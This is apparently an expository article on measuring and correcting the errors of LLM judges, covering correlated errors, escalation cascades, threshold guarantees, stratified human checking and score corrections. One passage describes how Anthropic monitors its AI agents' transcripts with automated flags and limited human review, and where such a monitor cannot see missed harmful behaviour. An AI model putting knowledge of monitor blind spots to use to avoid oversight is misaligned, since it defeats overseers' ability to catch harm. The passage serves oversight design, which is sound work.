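Correlated errors also limit how much majority voting helps. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is right about 81% of the time under a beta-binomial model, which assumes that some cases are easy for every judge and others are hard for all of them.

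*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a July 2026 audit of eight judges, measured this correlation by running the same judge several times on each case. On LLMBar, whose wrong answers are designed to look good, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models. Five runs of a Qwen3 judge were therefore worth about 1.0 independent verdict, and five runs of a MiniMax judge were worth about 1.3 to 1.4.

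With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose from 46.3% for one run to 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. This is weak evidence that extra votes add little, because the judge was right less than half the time. If its errors had been independent, five votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The two models' predictions of jury accuracy are better evidence. The model that assumed independent errors was off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. The model that included the measured correlation was off by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points.

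Different models should make less similar mistakes than repeated runs of one model, but the audit's mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Its measure, CAPA, is based on a calculation like Cohen's kappa. Two models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If the observed figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, the overlap is 0.5. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

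Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. The data came from multiple-choice tests and models available by early 2025, and the study doesn't establish what causes the correlation. Still, the result means that choosing judges from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent.

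Goel and colleagues also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after adjusting for accuracy. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

All four signals can fail together. Suppose the support company's chatbot invents a plausible cleaning procedure for the new product. A judge without the manual may pass the answer on every run with 95% confidence. Four other judges without the manual may agree, and the answer may closely resemble correct answers about kettles. Giving one judge the manual would probably reveal more than adding those four.

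### Sending doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

A company can accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person, which is called *escalation*. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts the company accepts without human review.

Xu and colleagues accepted their reward model's verdict when u was low and asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to judge the pair when u was high. For comparison, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of pairs chosen at random.

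| Benchmark | Pairs sent | Accuracy, unfamiliar pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs produced 86% of the improvement from sending all of them, and took 609 seconds instead of 1,113. Random selection was faster, at 541 seconds, because unfamiliar pairs required more reasoning.

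The method missed many errors caused by misleading style. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time. Sending 44.1% of the whole benchmark to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy on the hardest pairs to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9% when it judged all of them. Xu and colleagues set the threshold directly on u, which does not guarantee any particular accuracy for the accepted verdicts.

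Jung and colleagues did make such a promise. They used a *cascade*, in which Mistral-7B judges each pair first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs on which Mistral isn't confident enough, and GPT-4 judges what remains. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the cascade gives no verdict. They tested this on Chatbot Arena pairs, using 500 checked cases to set the thresholds.

| Judges | Target agreement | Measured agreement with people | Coverage | Cost |
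|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | none | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Full cascade | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Cascade without GPT-4 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
| Full cascade | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| Full cascade, five prompts per judge | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The cascade without GPT-4 used Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral-7B, instead. The last row shows that using five prompts rather than one for Simulated Annotators raised coverage by 2.3 percentage points but made the evaluation more than four times as expensive.

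Three to five people labeled each pair, and on average 82% of them chose the majority answer when the cascade had left the pair undecided, compared with 90% when it had judged the pair. Some undecided cases are therefore matters of taste, and sending them to one person would only add that person's opinion.

Escalation also works with current judges, though the savings depend on the task. Li and colleagues' combination of JEV and GPT-6, using a threshold fixed in advance, escalated 31% of 1,610 new pairs. It was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, it had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy, so it cost only a quarter less than GPT-6 alone.

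A stronger judge can't be relied on to correct errors in the uncertain verdicts sent to it, or to catch errors in confident verdicts if those were sent too. Across RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, GPT-6 was right on only 75% of the cases where JEV's confidence was below 0.9. On the 2,332 cases where JEV reported complete confidence, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two. Both were about 98% accurate on these cases, and some of the remaining errors were probably bad labels, but asking GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of them. For an uncertain verdict about facts, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* has the judge search for evidence or decline to answer, which would suit the case of the company's missing manual better than using a larger model.

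### How a threshold can guarantee agreement

For Jung and colleagues' guarantee, the user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding that rate, δ. The method then uses checked cases to find a confidence threshold.

Suppose the support company sets both α and δ to 10%. It starts with a high threshold and lowers it in steps fixed in advance. At each step, it counts the checked cases at or above the threshold, n, and the disagreements among them, k. If new cases are like the checked ones, k follows a binomial distribution with n trials and the unknown true disagreement rate R. The company computes an upper bound:

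R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

For any one threshold, the true rate exceeds this bound at most 10% of the time. The company keeps lowering the threshold as long as R⁺ stays at or below α. With 1,000 checked answers, it might find:

| Threshold | Answers at or above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 8.2% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 40 | 8% | 9.8% |
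| 0.85 | 600 | 54 | 9% | 10.7% |

It stops at 0.90 and accepts about half the verdicts. Even when the observed rate is 9%, the true rate could easily be above 10%. When Jung and colleagues relied on observed rates alone with GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, the accepted verdicts met the 85% target in only 54% of 1,000 trials. The cascade met it in 91% when it used the upper bound.

The company can test many thresholds without adding to its risk of choosing a bad one, because it stops at the first failure. A threshold is bad if its true disagreement rate is above α. The company can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. For a cascade of three judges, the company divides δ equally among them and sets each threshold on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided.

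This guarantee holds with any confidence measure, but a poor one lowers coverage, so *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) focuses on improving the confidence estimate.

The proof requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the checked ones, because otherwise R describes only the old cases. It also covers only the average over all accepted verdicts, so it guarantees little about the new product while answers about it are rare. If verdicts about the product grow to 30% of all accepted verdicts, and the judge is wrong on 25% of those and 8% of the others, overall disagreement will be about 13%, and the guarantee will no longer hold.

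Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds using some chatbots' answers and judging answers from others. At the 85% target, the cascade still succeeded in 91% of trials, though coverage fell to 55%. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because they divided the chatbots at random. The new ones therefore weren't consistently better or more persuasive than the old ones, whereas a company's next chatbot may well be.

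### Testing a signal on the new product

Before relying on any of these signals, the company should test it on a group of answers that it did not use to choose the signal or its threshold. The 200 labelled answers about the new product are suitable. The judge passed 140 of them, 90 good and 50 bad.

The company can pair each of the 50 bad answers with each of the 90 good ones and count how often the bad answer has the more doubtful verdict, with ties counting as half. If the count is 3,600 out of 4,500 pairs, the AUROC is 0.80. With this many answers, a useless signal would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about 95% of the time, so a result of 0.57 is no evidence that the signal works. The comparison uses only passed answers because most of the judge's errors on this product are passes. If failed answers were included, a signal that was merely lower for passes than for fails would look informative.

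The company should also count how many of the 50 bad answers fall on the accepted side of its threshold. If 20 do, escalation will miss 40% of the bad answers that the judge passes, even if the AUROC is high. The company can repeat the test on older products by leaving out one product line at a time and setting the threshold on the others.

A signal that scores 0.85 on familiar products, such as kettles, and 0.55 on the new one is still useful for the familiar products. For the new product, the company should ignore the signal and keep having someone read every answer that the judge passes.

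## Choosing which verdicts people should check

None of the signals of doubt is certain to work on the new product, so people still have to read some of the answers, and the company has to choose which. The monthly random check reaches only about five of the 500 answers about that product. Suppose two of the five are bad and the judge rejected only one of them. This result has a 42% chance if the judge rejects 70% of bad answers and a 50% chance if it rejects half, so it barely helps the company tell which rate is right.

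At that rate, the company would need more than three years to collect about 100 bad answers, the number it got at once from its separate sample of 200. From that sample, it estimated the judge's specificity at 50%, plus or minus 10 percentage points. For the answers written that month, the margin is about eight points because the company has already read 40% of them.

### What a clean sample rules out

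Some errors are so harmful that the company wants a limit on how common they are before it has seen one. For example, the chatbot might tell a customer to open the new product while it is plugged in, and the judge might pass the answer. Suppose people check n randomly chosen answers about the product and find no such error. If a share r of the answers contains one, the chance that all n checks come back clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The company can rule out any r that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest r it can't rule out satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

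r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Checks, all clean | Highest error rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

All five answers in the monthly check could be safe even if nearly half of the answers about the product were dangerous. When n checks find no errors and n is above about 30, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is almost the same as 3/n, which is easier to remember. Auditors use this calculation to decide how many invoices to open when a single fraudulent one would matter.

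If people check 1,000 random answers and find no dangerous ones, the rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence bound). At 100,000 answers a month, that would be 300 dangerous answers. Finding an error in the sample raises the bound, so keeping it at 5% takes 93 checks if one error turns up, instead of 59 if none do.

The formula assumes that people recognise the error when they read it. If they notice it only 80% of the time, the error rate could still be 6.2% after 59 checks that find nothing. If they don't know that the product is dangerous to open, no number of checks will reveal the error.

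### Checking some answers more often than others

The company can check the new product heavily and still report an unbiased estimate of the monthly total. It can use *stratified sampling*, which means dividing the answers into groups, checking a random sample from each at whatever rate it chooses, and weighting each checked answer by the size of its group divided by the number checked in that group. In the table, the company uses its usual 1,000 checks to estimate how many bad answers the judge passed.

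| Group | Answers | Checked | Weight | Bad answers passed, in the sample | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New product | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 50 | 125 |
| Refunds on a discontinued model | 40 | 40 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Everything else | 99,460 | 760 | 130.9 | 114 | 14,919 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 176 | 15,056 |

Without the weights, the company would estimate from 176 out of 1,000 that 17.6% of all answers are bad ones that the judge passed. The weighted estimate is 15.1%. Getting the extra detail makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a margin of about 2.5 percentage points instead of 2.2.

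If the company cared only about that total, it should barely oversample the new product. A rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 assigns checks in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the measured quantity within the group. It would give the new product about six of the 1,000 checks. If the company instead wanted to estimate total damage, and each missed error about the new product did ten times as much damage as any other, the rule would still assign it only about 57. It makes sense to check 200 because the company needs a separate figure for the new product, to decide whether it can use the judge there at all.

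Weights work only if every answer had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If the returns specialist picks answers that look suspicious, nobody knows what chance the other answers had. Her picks are still a good way to find errors, but the company should keep them out of the estimate.

### When people check only what the judge passed

Customers see only the answers that the judge passes, if the company holds back the rest. It is tempting to check only those. With unlimited time, people would then learn the top row of this table and nothing about how the bottom row divides:

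| | Truly good | Truly bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, people check | 45,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Judge fails, nobody checks | ? | ? | 40,000 |

The top row shows that 75% of the passed answers are good, which is the judge's *precision*. Sensitivity is 45,000 divided by all the good answers, including the ones the judge failed. Depending on how many good answers the judge failed, sensitivity could be anywhere from 53% to 100%, and specificity anywhere from 0% to 73%. Checking more passes would make the 75% more exact but wouldn't narrow either range.

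Like accuracy, precision can rise when the judge hasn't improved. If 90% of the chatbot's answers were good, the same judge would have a precision of 96%. A judge that passed answers at random would have a precision of 90%, so someone who read only the answers it passed would keep finding it right about nine times out of ten.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth (1978), in *Confidence in Judgment*, used this mechanism to explain why people stay confident in poor judgement. An employer sees how well her hires perform, but seldom learns how the applicants she rejected would have done. If most applicants are capable, most of her hires will succeed even if her interviews are worthless, and every success adds to her confidence. To discover the problem, she would have to follow up some of the rejected applicants, which she has little reason to do.

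### When people check only what the judge flagged

A team that looks for rare violations usually does the reverse and reads only the flagged answers. People who read every flag from the company's privacy judge will find the 90 violations it caught and none of the 10 it missed. Those 10 are among 8,920 cleared answers, so people would have to read about 2,300 randomly chosen ones to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Testing the judge on the company's separate set of known violations takes much less work.

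Anthropic monitors its own AI agents in a similar way. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week for further automated review, and people review about 50 of the most urgent cases. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the rate at one or two flags per 1,000 transcripts. The human reviews can show whether the most urgent flags are serious. To estimate how much harmful behaviour the system misses, people would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

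### Correcting for uneven checking

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. Patients with a positive screening test are more likely to have the biopsy that settles the diagnosis, so a study that includes only patients who had biopsies has too few people with negative tests. It usually overstates the test's sensitivity and understates its specificity. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes (1983) showed how to correct for this when researchers know how many patients had each test result.

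The support company can use their correction if it checks at least some failed answers. Suppose people check 600 of the 60,000 passes and only 40 of the 40,000 fails:

| | Good | Bad | Each one counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked passes | 450 | 150 | 100 |
| Checked fails | 5 | 35 | 1,000 |

Without weights, these 640 answers give a sensitivity of 450/455, or 99%, and a specificity of 35/185, or 19%. With the weights, the four counts become 45,000, 15,000, 5,000 and 35,000, and the rates return to 90% and 70%.

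The corrected sensitivity is still imprecise because it depends on only five good answers among 40 fails. Chance variation in that count alone means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 81% to 96%. The company should therefore check more fails and fewer passes.

The correction also assumes that, among answers with the same verdict, whether an answer gets checked doesn't depend on whether its verdict was right. If staff read a failed answer only after a customer complains that nobody replied, the failed answers they read may differ from the rest. The company can record the reason for each check and correct for it, but only if it can measure that reason.

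Sometimes the missing label can't be collected at all. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem in bail decisions in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Courts learn whether a defendant returns for trial only if they release him. They also act on information missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing, so the defendants they release may differ from those they detain, even when their records are similar.

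The company has this problem only if it judges answers by their results. A person can read an answer that the judge failed and decide whether it states the returns policy correctly, but if the company never sent the answer, nobody can observe whether it would have helped the customer. The company could send a small random share of the low-risk failed answers, such as those that failed for their tone, and record what happens.

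### Checking where two evaluators disagree

If two evaluators pick different winners and one answer is better, one evaluator must be wrong, so a person who checks that pair will find an error. Most checks of random pairs only confirm that both evaluators were right. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this idea to rank ten reward models with few judgements in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*.

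They took 1,000 questions from existing benchmarks, rewritten to make them less familiar, and collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Every reward model scored every answer, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models A and B and two answers to the same question, they then computed

discrepancy = |(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|

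If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 while reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, the discrepancy is |0.7 − (−0.5)| = 1.2. For each of the 45 possible pairs of the ten reward models, the researchers kept the ten answer pairs with the largest discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which answer in each pair was better, and a reward model won a point if it had picked that answer and the other model hadn't. The researchers then used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the reward models from these points.

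This took 450 judgements, 95.5% fewer than the 10,000 needed to judge every pair of answers. Judging 450 random pairs would have saved just as many, so random selection is a fairer comparison. Over five runs with different questions and answers, the method's ranking stayed almost the same, while rankings from random pairs varied much more.

Using an LLM as the arbiter seems to have done little harm here. Three researchers judged 200 of the selected pairs, and their majority verdict matched Claude's on 94.5%. But some of the disagreements are about taste. In one published example, two answers to a question about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff both debunk the myth of mass suicide and trace it to the same Disney film. Luo and colleagues count the preference for the shorter answer as a length bias because Claude chose the longer one.

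The ranking differs a lot from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which does much better on RewardBench 2, came last here, agreeing with Claude on only 24.9% of its selected pairs. The older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. These percentages can't measure absolute reliability, although Luo and colleagues treat them that way. When two models choose opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the average over all ten models has to be close to 50% (it is 49.9%) however good or bad the models are.

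The rescaling may also have affected the ranking. If a reward model's scores shift by a different constant for each question, their overall range widens, and rescaling to 0–1 shrinks the gaps between its scores for answers to the same question. The largest discrepancies with another model then occur where the other model's score gaps are large, so the two are compared mostly on the cases where the other model is most confident. Dividing each model's score gaps by its own typical gap would be fairer.

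The selected cases may also be useful for training. Luo and colleagues trained a reward model further on 4,500 of them. This raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points. They didn't train another copy on 4,500 random pairs, so the gain may have come from the extra data rather than from the way they chose it.

### Errors that every evaluator makes

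People who check only the cases where evaluators disagree will miss the ones that all the evaluators get wrong. Suppose the support company adds a second judge, and each judge is wrong on 20% of answers. Both are wrong on 12%, and each is wrong alone on another 8%. They disagree on 16% of answers, and someone who checks all of those will find every error that only one judge made, but those are just 40% of each judge's errors. If neither judge has the manual for the new product, most of their errors about it may be among the 60% they share.

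The company can divide its checks between verdicts where the judges disagree and verdicts where they agree. Of 100,000 answers, the judges disagree on 16,000 and agree on 84,000. If people check 500 at random from each group, each checked verdict has a weight of 32 in the first group and 168 in the second. People should find about 71 shared errors among the 500 agreed verdicts, which gives an estimate of 71 × 168, or about 12,000 shared errors. Checking only disagreements would find none of these, because the judges agree when they share an error.

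### Choosing a sample that resembles the whole

Sometimes a company only wants to know how closely a judge's marks follow an expert's, and the expert is expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation, which selects a typical sample instead of contentious cases.

The company first has several other language models mark every answer, which is cheap, and calculates how well the judge's marks correlate with theirs over the whole set. It then draws 20 random samples of the size it can afford to have an expert mark, and keeps the one whose correlation is closest to that of the whole set. If the overall correlation is 0.70 and the samples range from 0.45 to 0.85, it might keep one with 0.71. The expert marks only that sample, and the company uses the correlation between the expert's marks and the judge's as its estimate.

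The researchers tested this on 15 sets of human ratings, each with 300 items, covering stories, summaries and medical texts. They used five models as judges on each set, giving 75 test situations. On average across these situations and four measures of agreement, the method's estimate was 18.7% closer to the true figure than an estimate from a random sample. It needed 32.5% fewer human marks to reach the same average error. In one medical example, it needed 25 marks instead of 50, which saves $1,041.67 if an expert spends five minutes per mark and charges $500 an hour.

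A company that uses the method only once is less likely to benefit than the method's average results suggest. The method had a lower average error than random selection in 84% of comparisons, but in a single trial it beat a random sample only 54% of the time. The gain probably comes mainly from avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample, which matters most when samples are tiny. For the intraclass correlation, the method did better than random selection in 64% of trials with five marks and 48% with 50. It would therefore add little to the company's check of 200 answers about the new product.

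Metric Match works only if samples that are typical of how models agree with one another are also typical of how the judge agrees with people. It did worse than random selection in some tests, and Unell and colleagues suggest this assumption failed there. Every candidate sample starts as a random draw, so the method, unlike selection by disagreement, doesn't systematically leave out errors that all the models share. But it can't detect whether a sample contains too many or too few of these errors. Unell and colleagues also warn against confusing reliability with accuracy, because a judge that gives every answer one mark too many will still correlate perfectly with the expert.

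### Anthropic's ratings of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a public measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The measure depends on verdicts from Anthropic's own models, which rate the work using internal records, including the company's Slack chat messages.

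Mint describes the scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

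Neither Mint nor Business Today says how often these ratings agree with people's, which readers would need to know to estimate the margin of error on the 26%. But Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

If the model had wrongly counted much more than 1% of other work as led by Claude, the February share would have been above 1%. A constant rate of such errors therefore can't explain the rise, if the same model and instructions produced both figures. But the work changed a lot between February and August, so a model that rated February's records well could still misread August's.

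Mistakes between AL3 and AL4 would matter most, because at least 64% of the work is rated AL3. If one in ten of those ratings should have been AL4, the true share led by Claude would be more than six percentage points higher. If one in four of the AL4 ratings should have been AL3, it would be more than six points lower. People who checked only the work the model rated AL4 could find AL3 work that was rated too high, but not AL4 work that was rated too low.

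To find out how much Claude contributed, it would be better to have two people read the records of each piece of work, without seeing the model's rating, than to ask staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Both the two readers and the model would still miss anything that nobody wrote down.

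METR has since looked at Anthropic's research more closely, but its question was how fast Anthropic's models are improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it concluded that the models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's help is much of the reason. This is consistent with Claude doing more of the work, but it does little to show whether Claude leads 15% of it or 40%. Outsiders can't examine much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

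Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and says their tasks will include monitoring figures like this one. They could start by checking a random sample of 200 pieces of work rated AL3 and 200 rated AL4. If one in ten ratings at each level were wrong and the pieces were of similar size, those 400 checks would be enough to estimate the share of this work that Claude leads to within about three percentage points.

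## Correcting reported scores with human labels

The support company's judge passes 60% of the month's 100,000 answers, so a dashboard built on its verdicts will show a quality score of 60%, though only half of the answers are good. The score is too high because the judge passes 15,000 bad answers and fails only 5,000 good ones. Judging more answers would only reduce sampling error, which with 100,000 verdicts rarely moves the score by more than 0.3 percentage points. The company can correct the score using the 1,000 answers that people already label each month.

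### Working back from the pass rate

Call the share of answers that are truly good θ, and the share that the judge passes p. The judge's passes consist of good answers it rightly passes and bad answers it wrongly passes:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the company, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges and illustrates it with a judge that has the same error rates as the company's.

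The denominator, here 0.60, is Youden's J. It is the fraction of a real change that shows up in the raw score, so if the share of good answers rises by 10 points, the raw score rises by only 6. The raw score is also too high when fewer than 75% of answers are good and too low when more are. If a chatbot improves from 50% good answers to 90%, its raw score goes from 60% to 84%.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. A judge with these error rates should pass at least 30% of answers even if every answer is bad. If it passes 25%, the formula estimates that −8% of answers are good. Lee and colleagues set negative results to zero, which is reasonable when the sample is small. With 100,000 verdicts, a negative result means the error rates are wrong, and the company should find out why before it reports anything.

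Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. The usual 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while their interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Their intervals again contained the true figure at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to tell two similar chatbots apart.

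Correcting the scores of a judge that gives grades requires a larger table, which shows how often answers of each true grade receive each grade from the judge. With six grades, the table has 30 separate rates to estimate. In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that grade to about 312, and the correction lowered the estimate to about 265.

### What has to stay the same

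Lee and colleagues say that their estimate remains unbiased under distribution shift. This is true of one kind of shift, in which the share of good answers changes but the judge's error rates don't. If the chatbot improves until 90% of its answers are good, the judge passes 84%, and the old rates correct that to (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60 = 90%, so the company doesn't need new labels.

The new product causes a different kind of shift, because the judge's error rate on bad answers changes. Half of the answers about the product are good, but the judge rejects only 50% of the bad ones, so it passes 70% of all answers. Correcting with the old error rates gives (0.70 − 0.30)/0.60, or 67%, when the true figure is 50%. The corrected score is closer to the truth than the raw one, but it is still too high, and the company might trust it more because it has been corrected.

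Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / J from the old cases

For the new product, sensitivity hasn't changed and specificity has fallen by 0.20, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20/0.60, or about 17 percentage points. The same fall in specificity would cause a larger error with a judge that had a lower J.

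Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good, and their appendix warns that length, style or the type of prompt could break this assumption. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. That works only for differences somebody has thought of and labelled. Singh and colleagues' judges lost accuracy on stronger models' answers, which is a reason to expect other differences too.

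The company could correct the score using rates measured from its 200 labels for the new product, which gives (0.70 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.50 − 1) = 50%. It already knew this, because people had found 100 good answers among those 200.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without using the error rates. It takes the judge's average over the unchecked answers and subtracts its average error on the checked ones. If the judge passes 60% of both groups and people pass 50% of the checked answers, the judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high, and the estimate is 60 − 10 = 50%.

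Prediction-powered inference partly corrects for chance differences between the answers people check and the rest. Suppose that in one month the judge passes 62% of the checked answers and people pass 51%, while the judge passes 60% of the unchecked ones. The checked sample probably contains slightly too many good answers, so the method lowers the estimated pass rate from 51% to 60 − (62 − 51) = 49%.

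That adjustment is a little too large, because the judge's verdicts follow the truth only loosely. A tuned version, often called PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

estimate = human average on checked cases + λ × (judge's average on unchecked cases − judge's average on checked cases)

The best weight λ for the company is 0.62, which gives 51 + 0.62 × (60 − 62) = 49.8%. Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The company estimates λ from its labels, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and does little harm to the estimate.

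Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. For 1,000 random labels, 99,000 unchecked answers and the company's error rates, their formulas give these 95% margins, in percentage points:

| Method | 50% of answers good | 90% of answers good |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±3.1 | ±1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.0 | ±3.3 |
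| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 | ±2.1 |
| Tuned version | ±2.5 | ±1.6 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than throwing the judge away. Its variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m_bad + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m_good] / J²

where n is the number of unchecked answers, and m_bad and m_good are the numbers of bad and good answers among the labelled ones. Dividing by J², here 0.36, nearly triples the uncertainty. The method also wastes information, because it uses the labels to estimate the error rates but ignores the fact that people found half of the labelled answers to be good.

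Lee and colleagues acknowledge that human labels alone can be more precise than their method. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the method to be more precise, even in the most favourable case. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

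They also propose dividing the labels unevenly between good and bad answers to narrow the interval. For a chatbot with 90% good answers, their rule would use about 250 of the company's 1,000 labels on bad answers. The margin would be ±3.4 points, which is better than the ±4.0 from an even split but no better than the ±3.3 from an ordinary random sample. Finding 250 bad answers would also take about 2,500 labels, because only 10% of the answers are bad.

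Chen and colleagues prove that basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for pass-or-fail verdicts the tuned version is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The basic version can still do worse than human labels alone, as in the right-hand column, so there is little reason to leave out the tuning.

These comparisons assume that people have labeled a random sample of the answers the company is reporting on. If the company uses last month's labels instead, prediction-powered inference gives a wrong estimate once the chatbot improves. It would subtract the old 10-point error from the judge's new pass rate of 84% and report 74%, when the true rate is 90%. Rogan–Gladen would correctly report 90%. The company should use the tuned method in any month when it has new labels, and keep Rogan–Gladen for months when it has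 none and has good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed. None of these methods corrects mistakes in the human labels.

### How many labels the judge is worth

The gain from the tuned method depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With m labels among N answers, the labels are worth

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

For the company, ρ² is 0.375, so its 1,000 human labels, combined with the judge's scores, give an estimate about as precise as 1,590 human labels would alone. The judge scores 99,000 more answers than people do, which adds as much precision as about 590 more human labels would.

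Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can make a set of human labels more useful than twice as many human labels alone.

For example, suppose a chatbot and its judge are both right 90% of the time. In the best case, the judge rejects all the bad answers, which are 10% of the total, and its only mistakes are rejecting good answers, which are another 10%. Half of its rejections are then wrong. Its ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge.

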